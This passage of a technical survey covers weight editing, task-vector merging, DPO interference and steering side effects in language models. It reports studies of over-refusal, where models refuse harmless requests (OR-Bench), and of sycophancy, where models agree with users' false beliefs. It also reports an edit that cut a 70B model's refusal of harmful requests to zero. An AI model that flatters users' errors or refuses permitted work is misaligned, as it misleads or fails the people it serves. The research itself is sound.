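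*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, by Gu, Fu and colleagues, reports that small modules such as LoRA updates, too, often lose much of their performance when the base model changes. A developer should therefore test a transferred difference on the new model, even after a routine update.

### What the edit saves

The arithmetic takes little compute, but someone has to run the training that produced the difference, so the edit only replaces further training runs.

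By this measure, subtraction often saves no work. Ilharco and colleagues had to fine-tune a model on toxic comments, and the obvious alternative was a similar run on harmless comments. Subtraction reduces the work only if somebody has already trained the badly behaved model.

The full DPO run for Zephyr took about 12 GPU-hours. Training for a fifth of that run took 2.5 GPU-hours and searching for α took another 0.5, so extrapolation saved 75% of the GPU time. The search could also run on a single small GPU, whereas training used eight large ones.

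Transferring the difference between two checkpoints can replace a fine-tuning run each time a base model changes. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish for 30,000 steps, then added the resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned 3.0 model. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored higher than the fine-tuned 3.0 model, and the same procedure lowered its score slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%.

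A developer who can do more training can also use a transferred difference as a starting point. The OLMo checkpoint that had dropped to 17.3% reached 78.7% after further fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning alone. That comparison is biased towards the transfer, because the better model drew on two training runs, one of them on an earlier checkpoint. Lin and colleagues also found that models with a transferred difference learned faster, which is more useful to a developer who has already done the first run and needs only the second.

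## What happens when several behaviours are edited at once?

Task vectors are as easy to add to one another as to a new model, so one can build a separate edit for each unwanted behaviour and apply them all. However, edits that work well alone can fail in combination, because people usually compute each closed-form edit without accounting for the others. Preference fine-tuning can handle several behaviours in a single run on mixed pairs, so each update depends on all of them.

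### Two projections in a row

Suppose one behaviour has the direction a = (1, 0), another has the direction b = (0.5, 0.866), 60 degrees away, and an MLP block's output is (1, 1). Removing a leaves (0, 1). That vector has a component of 0.866 along b, and subtracting 0.866b leaves (−0.433, 0.25). Removing b has therefore changed the component along a from 0 to −0.433, which is opposite in sign to the original component.

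Removing b after a brings back a component along a equal to −(a · b)(b · v′), where v′ is the vector after the removal of a. The two projections commute only if a and b are perpendicular or parallel. Otherwise, the order of removal changes the resulting model.

| Edit | Result | Component along a | Component along b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.366 |
| Remove a, then b | (−0.433, 0.25) | −0.433 | 0 |
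| Remove b, then a | (0, −0.183) | 0 | −0.158 |
| Add the two separate weight changes | (−0.683, −0.183) | −0.683 | −0.5 |
| Remove the joint span | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two weight changes, as with task vectors, is the worst option here. Both changes are computed from the original weights, so each subtracts the part that a and b share, and their sum subtracts it twice.

The joint span of a and b is the set of all their linear combinations. To remove it, a user subtracts from b its part along a and rescales the rest to length one, which gives (0, 1). The user then deletes a and (0, 1) together. This makes the components along a and b exactly zero, but it deletes more, and in this example it leaves nothing.

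A real model has more dimensions, though the deletions can still add up. Uppaal and colleagues made 19 separate harm edits for Mistral 7B, each deleting ten directions. Combined, these edits could delete up to 190 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, or nearly 5%. The harms probably share some directions, so the true figure would be lower. But deleting just ten directions for toxicity raised Mistral's perplexity by about 7%.

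Repeating the removals in turn brings the result ever closer to that of the joint-span edit. *Most Iterations of Projections Converge* (Thimm, 2023) describes Halperin's theorem that projecting a vector onto several subspaces in a fixed cycle brings it ever closer to its projection onto their intersection. The theorem applies here because each removal projects onto the subspace it leaves intact. In the example, each further removal halves the vector, so ten of them leave about a thousandth of it.

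Another approach is to find the second direction only after removing the first. *Null It Out* (2020) does this to remove information such as a protected attribute from a model's vectors. It fits a classifier, projects out the classifier's direction, and fits the next classifier to the cleaned vectors. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the projections give the same result in any order.

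Rerunning ProFS on an edited model wouldn't guarantee this, because attention blocks and unedited layers can still add a to the residual stream. The user would have to remove a from the activation differences before the SVD, as ProFS already does with the corpus mean.

Steering vectors raise a similar problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes removing the first vector's direction from the second before applying both. With a and b from the example, plain addition gives (1.5, 0.866), which is 50% too strong along each direction. Removing a from b first gives (1, 0.866), which is exact along a and 25% too strong along b.

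Edits at different layers may also interfere with each other. An edit in an early layer changes the input to later layers, where directions fitted to unedited activations may then no longer match their traits (*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, 2026). Recomputing the later directions after each edit should help, but each edit then depends on the ones before it, so removing one means redoing those that follow.

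### When do trained updates add up?

DPO's first step has no such ordering problem. All pairs count equally at the start, so with plain gradient descent and a loss summed over pairs, the first step is

Δθ = (ηβ/2) Σ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the gradient feature of pair i. The sum over all the pairs for two behaviours equals the sum for one plus the sum for the other. Two separate first steps therefore add up to exactly the first step on the combined data. This is true of the real network as well as the linearized model. It isn't true of Adam's sign-based first step, since the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs.

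Even in the linearized model, the parameter changes from full training runs on separate behaviours don't generally add up to the change from training on them all together. This is because each preference pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−βm), depends on its total margin m, which includes any contribution from training on other behaviours.

Suppose two behaviours have one preference pair each, with features φ_A and φ_B of length one, and β = 1. Training on one pair alone for time t gives a margin m satisfying m + e^m = 1 + t. If the dot product of the features is ρ, training on both pairs together gives each a margin satisfying m + e^m = 1 + (1 + ρ)t. Adding the weight changes from separate training instead multiplies each pair's separate margin by 1 + ρ. The table shows the results for t = 10.

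| Relation between the features | Dot product ρ | Margin after adding separate runs | Margin after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| They support each other | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| They are at right angles | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| They conflict | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

When the behaviours support each other, joint training slows down once the margins are large, but the separate runs keep going, so their sum overshoots. When the behaviours conflict, joint training partly compensates by keeping a higher weight on both pairs. Summing separate runs can't do this, so merging works worst for conflicting behaviours, which is where a developer most needs it.

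With many pairs, the same reasoning applies to every dot product between a feature for one behaviour and a feature for the other. If they are all zero, neither run affects the other's margins and the two weight changes add up exactly. If they are all small, the sum is a good approximation, at least for runs that are not too long.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, introduced the term weight disentanglement for the property that makes adding task vectors safe. A model has it if each task vector affects only the inputs that belong to its own task. For two tasks with vectors τ₁ and τ₂ and any scales α₁ and α₂ in some range, this means

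f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1

and the same with the roles reversed if x belongs to task 2. On all other inputs the output stays at f(x; θ₀).

A second-order expansion shows what can go wrong. For an input from task 1 and scales of 1,

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) + g · τ₂ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where g and H are now the gradient and second derivatives of the model's output. Everything after f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) is interference. The terms g · τ₂ and ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ are the effect that τ₂ would have alone. The cross term τ₁ᵀHτ₂ appears only when both edits are present. It resembles the term that can spoil a transferred difference, because adding τ₂ gives τ₁ a different base model to act on.

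Suppose a score for the first behaviour is 3w₁ − 2w₁w₂, τ₁ changes w₁ from 0 to 1, and τ₂ does the same to w₂. The edit τ₁ alone gives a score of 3, and τ₂ alone leaves it at 0. Together they give a score of 1. A user who tested each edit separately would find no interference, yet the combination loses two thirds of the benefit. The cross term, −2w₁w₂, is second-order, so it grows faster than the first-order term as the scales of the edits increase.

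Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement in CLIP models, which match images to text, by counting how often adding the second task vector changed a model's predictions on the first task, and the reverse. Predictions rarely changed near the pretrained weights, but they changed more often once the vectors' scaling factors went above 1. They also changed often in networks with random starting weights, so pretraining seems to create disentanglement.

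Adding the task vectors for eight image tasks to one small CLIP model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, about three quarters of what the separate models achieved. Training and running the models in linearized form raised it to 76.5%, or 85% of the separate models' accuracy. A linearized model has no cross term, but the g · τ₂ term can still cause interference.

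Linearity is only part of the explanation, however. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used only the linear effect of the ordinary task vectors, accuracy fell to 57.1%. The ordinary vectors therefore relied on nonlinear effects, yet still combined fairly well.

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reduced the error further by adding a penalty to linearized training. The remaining error occurred mostly at scales above 1, and it stayed close to zero when both tasks had the same scale.

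Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, suggest that some task vectors don't interfere with each other's tasks because the tasks use different features inside the network. They prove that, in the linearized model, tasks with no features in common don't interfere. As evidence that pretrained models nearly meet this condition, they show that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with several hundred entries are nearly at right angles too.

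For tasks that do share features, Liu, Yin and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of each weight change at right angles to each other, which improved several merging methods. The penalty doesn't help with combining checkpoints that already exist.

The definition also fits language behaviours less well than image tasks. Photographs of cars and handwritten digits are separate sets of inputs, but helpfulness and harmlessness both apply to a question about mixing cleaning products. To avoid this overlap, Sasaki and Sato treat a whole preference pair, with its prompt and both responses, as the input. Two data sets then rarely share an input, even if they share prompts, so the mathematics works. But a model in use receives only a prompt, and its answer has to satisfy both preferences.

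### Do DPO updates interfere less than supervised ones?

Sasaki and Sato tested their theory on two sizes of GPT-2. They trained each model for helpfulness on 100 examples, scaled the resulting direction to length one, and took its dot product with the average gradient feature for a second data set. The second data set was either the harmless half of the same collection of human judgements or UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They also took the 1% of weights that mattered most for each data set and measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights in both groups divided by the number in either.

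| Second data set | Model | Dot product: supervised | Dot product: DPO | Ratio | Jaccard overlap: supervised | Jaccard overlap: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | GPT-2 small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 35 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Harmless | GPT-2 medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 17 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-2 small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 11 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-2 medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 23 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

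DPO probably reduces interference by less than the headline factor of 11 to 35. Sasaki and Sato include β in the gradient features for DPO but not in the supervised features. Scaling the helpfulness direction to length one removes β from that side of the dot product, but β remains in the average feature for the second data set. Halving β would therefore halve the reported interference for DPO even if the gradients were the same.

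The paper gives no value for β in its main text or appendix. If β was 0.1, a common choice, dividing by it raises the DPO figure for GPT-2 medium on the harmless data from 0.191 to 1.91, compared with 3.22 for supervised training. The four ratios would then lie between 1.1 and 3.5, or between about 6 and 18 if β was 0.5.

The DPO dot product also measures the effect on the gap between preferred and rejected responses, while the supervised one measures the effect on the probability of the preferred response alone. Learning to write one kind of chat answer will usually make other chat answers more probable, so some of the supervised "interference" may be harmless or even useful. An average can hide large effects of opposite sign on individual pairs. A better measure would divide the effect on the second data set by the effect on the first, which would cancel β.

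The Jaccard overlap, which doesn't depend on β, supports the general conclusion. For GPT-2 medium on the harmless data, it was 11.4% for DPO and 49.3% for supervised training. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.5%, so DPO's updates for different preferences are far from separate.

β does not directly distort the merging test either. Sasaki and Sato added the helpful and harmless task vectors for GPT-2 medium and chose one common scale on validation data. With DPO, performance fell from 0.668 to 0.641 on helpfulness and from 0.645 to 0.619 on harmlessness. With supervised training, it fell from 0.631 to 0.521 and from 0.625 to 0.523. The losses were thus about 0.03 for DPO and 0.10 to 0.11 for supervised training.

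Judging by their size, these scores are probably accuracies at picking the preferred response. If so, guessing would give 0.5, and the merged supervised models had lost nearly everything they had learned. The DPO models kept most of their improvement. However, the scale seems to have been chosen separately for each target behaviour, so there may be no single merged model that achieved both DPO scores.

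### Combining preferences in a linearized model

Removing the cross term should make preference updates easier to combine. Erdogan's helpfulness and verbosity differences, each trained on 6,000 pairs, show how much this helps. A reward model produced the scores below, and every row uses the helpfulness difference at full strength. At large scales, the verbosity difference makes answers much less verbose.

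| Scale of verbosity difference | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: verbosity | Linearized DPO: helpfulness | Linearized DPO: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 55.1 |
| 1 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 51.7 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 10.0 | 44.7 | 20.6 |

With ordinary DPO, helpfulness collapses between scales of 1 and 3. Part of the difference from linearized DPO arises because ordinary DPO produces very terse answers at lower scales. The linearized model at a scale of 4.5 is about as verbose as the ordinary model at 2, and its helpfulness is 46.6 against 39.2. This advantage is much smaller than a comparison at equal scales suggests.

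Even this gap is uncertain, partly because the test used only 100 prompts. The ordinary DPO model with no verbosity difference also scored inconsistently on helpfulness, at 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3 in three separate sweeps. Decoding was deterministic, so the model should have given almost the same answers each time. The unexplained 19-point discrepancy is about as large as the collapse itself, although the collapse appears at every scale from 2 upwards.

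A second measure gives clearer evidence: the share of held-out pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more helpful answer. For ordinary DPO, adding the verbosity difference at half strength cut this accuracy from 80% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. For linearized DPO, accuracy stayed at about 80% at half strength and was still 74% at five times full strength. Interference can therefore be severe well within the normal range of scales. The reward model's scores for generated answers barely changed at half strength, so testing only generated text would have missed this interference.

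The two ordinary DPO differences were nearly at right angles in most layers. The angle between task vectors did not predict the problem here, though checking it takes little compute. The terms that matter in the expansion are the cross term and each vector's alignment with the other behaviour's gradients, and the angle between the vectors alone does not determine either.

A linearized model takes longer to train and has to calculate a derivative every time it runs. Adding the same differences to an ordinary model would bring back the nonlinear terms.

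### Merging models against mixing data

A developer with several preference data sets can train one model on all of them or train separate models and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They grouped ten public data sets into five sets by what the labels measured. For each of two instruction-tuned models, they either ran DPO on the mixed data or ran it on each set separately and merged the five resulting models. The table shows the average relative improvement over the original model across the three qualities.

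| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, simple rule for proportions | +3.9% | +0.2% |
| Mixed data, best of three methods | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Weight averaging | +7.4% | 0.0% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| Task singular vector merging | +13.0% | +2.5% |
| RESM | +15.0% | +3.4% |

Task singular vector merging applies an SVD to each layer of each task vector, keeps the strongest directions, and makes the directions from different tasks orthogonal before adding them. RESM, from Yang, Jin and colleagues, also gives less weight to changes that look like noise and keeps a different number of directions in each layer. Both methods handle overlap between tasks before adding the edits, much as removing the joint span does for projections.

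Plain addition did much worse. On each model, only four of the 13 merging methods tested beat the best data mixture, and only the two that use an SVD did so on both models. Most merges beat the simple mixing rule on Llama. The merging formula therefore matters at least as much as whether one merges or mixes. Testing 13 merges against three mixtures also gives merging more chances to score best.

Most of the gain on Llama also comes from one test. RESM improved helpfulness by 1.4%, honesty by 8.8% and harmlessness by 34.7%. The harmlessness score averages a safety test and OR-Bench, which measures whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3, while the safety score fell slightly from 91.2 to 89.9. The best data mixture scored higher than RESM on helpfulness and the safety test, so a developer who cared little about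 unnecessary refusals could reasonably prefer mixing data.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, an earlier paper with the same title, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about safety and general quality in six languages. They started from Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, and merged a version trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data. They compared the merged model with one trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The results for DPO were as follows.

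| Model | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate against Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety mixture | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% |

A linear merge is a weighted average of the weights. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs by a vote. DARE-TIES discards changes at random before applying TIES.

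SLERP and DARE-TIES beat the mixture on both measures, while linear merging and TIES each did better on one and worse on the other. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing. But the model trained only on safety data, without any merging, also beat the mixture on both measures, and it matched or beat the linear and TIES merges on both. Safety and general quality hardly conflicted in these DPO runs, so the experiment is a weak test of whether merging can resolve conflicts. Aakanksha and colleagues also searched over merging settings but kept the comparison mixture at 15%.

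Their results do support the idea that DPO differences combine better than supervised ones. Averaged over the four methods, merging DPO models improved safety by 2.2 points compared with the mixture. Merging supervised models reduced safety by 4.6 points, though it improved general quality more than merging DPO models did.

In *OrthAlign* (2025), plain averaging did clearly worse than DPO. On a Llama-3 model trained with UltraFeedback, averaging models for helpfulness and harmlessness gave a mean score of 59.8 across the two qualities, compared with 69.4 for DPO. *OrthAlign*'s own method, which uses orthogonal subspaces to keep the objectives apart, scored 79.0. Even more careful merging didn't reliably beat training, since task singular vector merging scored 67.4 on this data set, below DPO, but 70.9 on a second, where DPO scored 65.2.

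Developers who can train the model can also limit interference as it arises. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, calculate gradients on a few small sets of general examples and remove their directions from every safety update. To first order, the update then leaves performance on those examples unchanged. When they applied this to supervised training followed by DPO, the average gain across safety and general tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

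The same calculation could improve a closed-form edit. In the earlier example, subtracting the toxic task vector moved the model along (−2, −3), where the second coordinate tracked informal style. Removing the component along the style gradient, (0, 1), would leave (−2, 0). This needs a few gradients but no training loop. However, it protects the other behaviours only for small changes. Sun and colleagues recalculate their gradients periodically during training because the protected directions shift, but a single edit can't do this.

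As with other checkpoint-based edits, merging saves work only after the first round of training. A developer can then change the balance between behaviours, or add a new one, without changing the existing weight differences.

### How to build a table of effects

Before combining edits, a user should know what each one does to every behaviour of interest. The single-objective runs by Yang, Jin and colleagues already form a small table of this kind. For Mistral-7B, the relative changes were:

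| DPO training for | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +1.9% | −2.5% | +1.8% |
| Honesty | −2.7% | +4.9% | −5.2% |
| Harmlessness | +0.5% | −5.1% | +1.5% |

Training for harmlessness lowered honesty by more than it raised harmlessness. On Llama-3-8B, the same training lowered honesty by only 0.3%, so a table made for one model can't be reused for another.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built much larger tables, covering 67 behaviours in each of three models. They studied steering vectors, but their procedure needs little change for weight edits:

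1. List the behaviours to measure, including some that no edit targets, and collect prompts on which each could appear. Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts, from coding questions to borderline-harmful requests.
2. For each edit, find the range of scales at which the model still writes coherent text. Generate four answers per prompt at each of five scales in that range.
3. Have a separate judge model score every answer for every behaviour.
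4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the scale increases. The average slope, multiplied by the width of the range, is the entry in the table.
5. Compare each average slope with its variation between prompts, correct for the number of comparisons, and run a random edit of the same size as a control.

A full table took about 128,000 answers per model. Five edits would need 5 × 5 × 4 × 96 = 9,600 answers, which a small group could manage.

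Side effects were common, with 33% to 50% of behaviour pairs showing a significant effect. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation, so a user with little time should at least measure answer length and detail.

The table needs separate entries for the effect of A on B and of B on A. In the linearized model, first-step DPO edits would affect each other's margins equally, because φ_A · φ_B = φ_B · φ_A. Steering vectors lack this symmetry, and Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The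 similarity between two directions is the same in both orders, so it can't predict such cases. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Each entry also applies only to a particular edit, not to every edit that targets the same behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares two ways of calculating a vector to reduce one type of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One vector also reduced a second type of hallucination, and the other made it worse.

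If the effects are roughly linear, the table can help the user choose a scale for each edit. Suppose edit A lowers toxicity by 10 points and raises unnecessary refusals by 4, while edit B lowers refusals by 8 and raises toxicity by 2. To lower toxicity by 10 and leave refusals unchanged, the scales a and b must satisfy 10a − 2b = 10 and 4a = 8b, which gives a = 1.11 and b = 0.56.

The user must then test the combination itself, because measuring each edit alone does not reveal the cross term. With five edits there are only ten pairs to test. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports such a test for 19 personality traits at the highest steering strength. Of the 171 pairs, 64 combined constructively, 67 had one dominant trait, and 40 combined destructively. In all 40 destructive pairs, both traits were easy to steer individually, so edits that work well alone may not work well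 together.

Further training can make the table outdated. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second, unrelated behaviour at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning that linked the two behaviours, steering towards the first did produce the second. Each condition had only ten questions, but this change is reason enough to remeasure the table after any substantial training.

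## Do the results hold for larger models?

Kernel theory gives some reason to expect edits based on the first gradient to work better on larger models, because an infinitely wide network behaves exactly like its linearized model.

A small example shows why width helps. Take the margin 3w + 2w² from earlier and spread it over n weights:

m = (1/√n) · Σ (3wᵢ + 2wᵢ²)

Each weight has to move by 1/√n for the first-order term to reach 3. The second-order term then adds 2/√n, which is 2 for a single weight, 0.2 for 100 weights and 0.02 for 10,000. When the change is spread over more weights, each one moves less and its gradient changes less.

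Real models don't grow wide enough for width alone to ensure that the results hold. The internal vectors of GPT-2 medium have 1,024 entries and those of Llama-3.1-70B have 8,192. If the error shrinks with the square root of the width, as in the example, this eightfold increase reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. But the relative error also grows in proportion to the margin, so training that makes the margins three times as large would cancel this reduction. Developers often train large models for longer and on more varied preferences, and large models have more layers, which adds nonlinearity. Sasaki and Sato warn that the linear approximation may not hold throughout DPO training of large models.

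Even if a network were exactly linear, training would still shift towards the hardest pairs. Linearity also wouldn't help a projection, because a projection ignores which response people preferred. So only experiments can show whether the results hold for larger models.

### Which models have researchers tested?

For each main result so far, the table gives the largest model and the preference training that researchers ran on it.

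| Result | Largest model | Preference training on that model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of ProFS with DPO's first gradient | GPT-2 medium (0.4B) | First gradient only, up to 128 pairs |
| Interference between behaviours | GPT-2 medium (0.4B) | DPO, 100 pairs |
| Scaling linearized DPO differences | Llama (1B) | DPO, 6,000 pairs per behaviour |
| Fixed vector for broad preferences | Gemma-2-2B | SimPO on UltraFeedback |
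| Multilingual safety edit | Qwen2.5-7B | MPO |
| Subtracting a toxic task vector | Llama-2-7B | None |
| Extrapolating a short DPO run | Zephyr (7B) | DPO, full run of 478 steps |
| Changing each neuron by 1% | Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, 24,576 pairs |
| PALRS steering vector | Llama (8B) | DPO and SimPO, up to 10,000 pairs |
| ProFS and GLOSS on toxicity | Qwen3-14B | DPO, 2,000 pairs |
| HeadEdit | Qwen3-14B | None (DPO only up to 4B) |

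The largest direct comparison between an activation-based edit and DPO used a 14-billion-parameter model and covered only toxicity. The edits showed no sign of weakening up to that size. On the 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, GLOSS cut toxicity by 44%, 44% and 54%, while DPO cut it by 22%, 13% and 38%.

The amount of training data is as much of a problem as model size. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a more typical DPO run, with three passes through 64,000 examples, 32 times as many examples as the DPO baseline on Qwen3-14B had. Among the activation-based edits that target one behaviour, only the 1% rule was compared with DPO trained on tens of thousands of pairs, and that was on an 8B model.

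### What changes with size?

Sasaki and Sato measured the sparsity of DPO's gradients over the widest range of model sizes. The share of near-zero entries stayed above 90% in every model and showed no trend over a 70-fold increase in size. For supervised fine-tuning, the share rose from about 4% in the GPT-2 models to between 14% and 20% in the larger ones, so the gap between the two methods narrowed slightly. Each figure comes from one representative gradient, so small differences mean little.

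Interference between DPO updates was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but two small models are too few to establish a trend. On the helpful and harmless data, interference between supervised updates fell more from small to medium than interference between DPO updates did.

Another of their measurements suggests the opposite. The hardest pairs dominated Llama-3-8B's training more after three epochs than they did GPT-2 medium's after 1,000. If larger models fit the easy pairs sooner, the average gradient becomes a worse summary of the run. But the two models were trained on different data, so size may not be the cause.

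Behaviours may also spread over more components as models grow. Pandey (2026), *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Pandey looked for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) whose output changed most when a user's stated opinion was wrong instead of right. Replacing the output of these heads with its average changed the behaviour of Mistral 7B but had no such effect at 70B, probably because other parts of the network could do the same job. An edit to a few components might therefore fail on a large model.

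Removing a direction from the residual stream still had a strong effect at that size, but it made the models more sycophantic. When Pandey removed the "sycophancy direction", agreement with false claims rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. The direction was the average difference between prompts with wrong and correct opinions, so it seems to encode that the user is mistaken. Without that information, the model is less likely to disagree. A projection edit targeting this direction would risk the same result.

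Pandey also trained two smaller models to be less sycophantic, using DPO with 1,000 pairs. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey did not run DPO on the 27B and 70B models, so the projection's failure on those models can't be compared with DPO.

### An edit to a single layer

In 2026, Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reported much better results from a weight edit on eleven models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The edit changes one MLP matrix and needs no preference pairs, because the direction comes from the weights themselves. An SVD writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

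W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The edit compresses the dominant part. In the simplest case, with a strength c between 0 and 1, this gives

W′ = W − cσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ = (I − cu₁u₁ᵀ)W

If the singular values are 10 and 2, then c = 0.3 reduces the first to 7 and leaves the second unchanged. This is the partial projection (I − λP)W from earlier, with an unusual way of choosing the direction. A negative c amplifies the direction.

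A signal-to-noise ratio, calculated from each layer's singular values, identifies the layer to edit. The strength of the edit has to stay far below 1 divided by that ratio, so well below 0.2 for a layer with a ratio of 5.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* reports that compression reduced sycophancy in ten of the eleven models, by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the same direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts, which shows that the direction can produce the behaviour as well as suppress it.

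Strong compression damaged other abilities, and the damage was not proportional to the compression strength. At a suitable strength, one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, became less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3. The model's singular values were an early sign of this, as they showed compliance with the user spread over many directions instead of a dominant few. Noël uses this spread to sort models into localised, weakly localised and distributed types, so someone could check whether the edit is likely to work before trying it. The failure is unlikely to come from attention limited to a window of recent tokens. Noël describes this Mistral model as the only one in the set with that limit in every layer, but Mistral had dropped the design by version 0.2.

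Neither paper's abstract mentions a comparison with DPO or any other fine-tuning, so the results don't show that the edit can replace training. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) tested fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy on Llama-2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, so a trained baseline would have been available.

The measure is also narrow. Noël counted how often a model picked the sycophantic answer in a forced choice. If there were two options, a model that the edit had reduced to guessing would pick that answer half the time, so guessing could explain a fall from 81% to 50%. But it can't explain the largest reduction, which must have ended at 23% or lower. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and a forced choice about facts gives little evidence about praise.

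### What a review found about larger models

Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods in April 2026. Only about half of the methods had results on models with more than 12 billion weights, and most studies used the Llama family. The reviewers included only one weight edit, ProFS, and listed it as tested only on small models.

They then ran their own tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They left out weight edits, reasoning that these mainly filter toxic content, which was outside the safety questions they were studying. They did test two methods that change activations. One adds a steering vector. The other, spectral editing, uses projections to keep directions linked to good examples and suppress those linked to bad ones, so it is more similar to a projection edit. The table shows a judge model's scores for open-ended answers. The steering vector targeted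 sycophancy, and the spectral edit targeted truthfulness.

| Model | Unedited | Steering vector | Spectral edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.18 | 1.74 | 7.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.96 | 3.36 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.50 | 4.83 | 7.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.95 | 6.40 | 1.00 |

The steering vector harmed the 70B model less than it harmed the smaller models, but the spectral edit ruined the 70B model's answers and cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 88% to zero. Yet its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions barely changed, from 41.1% to 40.9%, and its general knowledge score fell by only two points. Multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

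This result comes from one method with one group of settings, and better tuning might have made it work, since Si and colleagues found methods of this kind highly sensitive to their settings. Still, the result means that good results at 7B and 8B don't guarantee good results at 70B.

### Are there any comparisons above 30 billion weights?

There appears to be no published comparison of projection edits with preference training at this size. The closest evidence concerns checkpoint differences. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the difference between Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and base models and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model. The 70-billion-weight version reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score without any new training.

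The older Instruct model is a better baseline, as it was in the earlier transfer between the 8B versions of these models. These are the averages over the twelve tests that Cao and colleagues report.

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 58.9 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 base with the Llama 3 difference | 59.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66.3 | 80.1 |

At 70B, the edited model was no better on average than the older model that supplied the weight difference. The edited model scored 95% as high as Llama 3.1 Instruct at 70B, compared with 90% at 8B, but the older model also came closer at the larger size. The gap therefore narrowed because Meta's newer training added less to the larger model, not because the transfer worked better.

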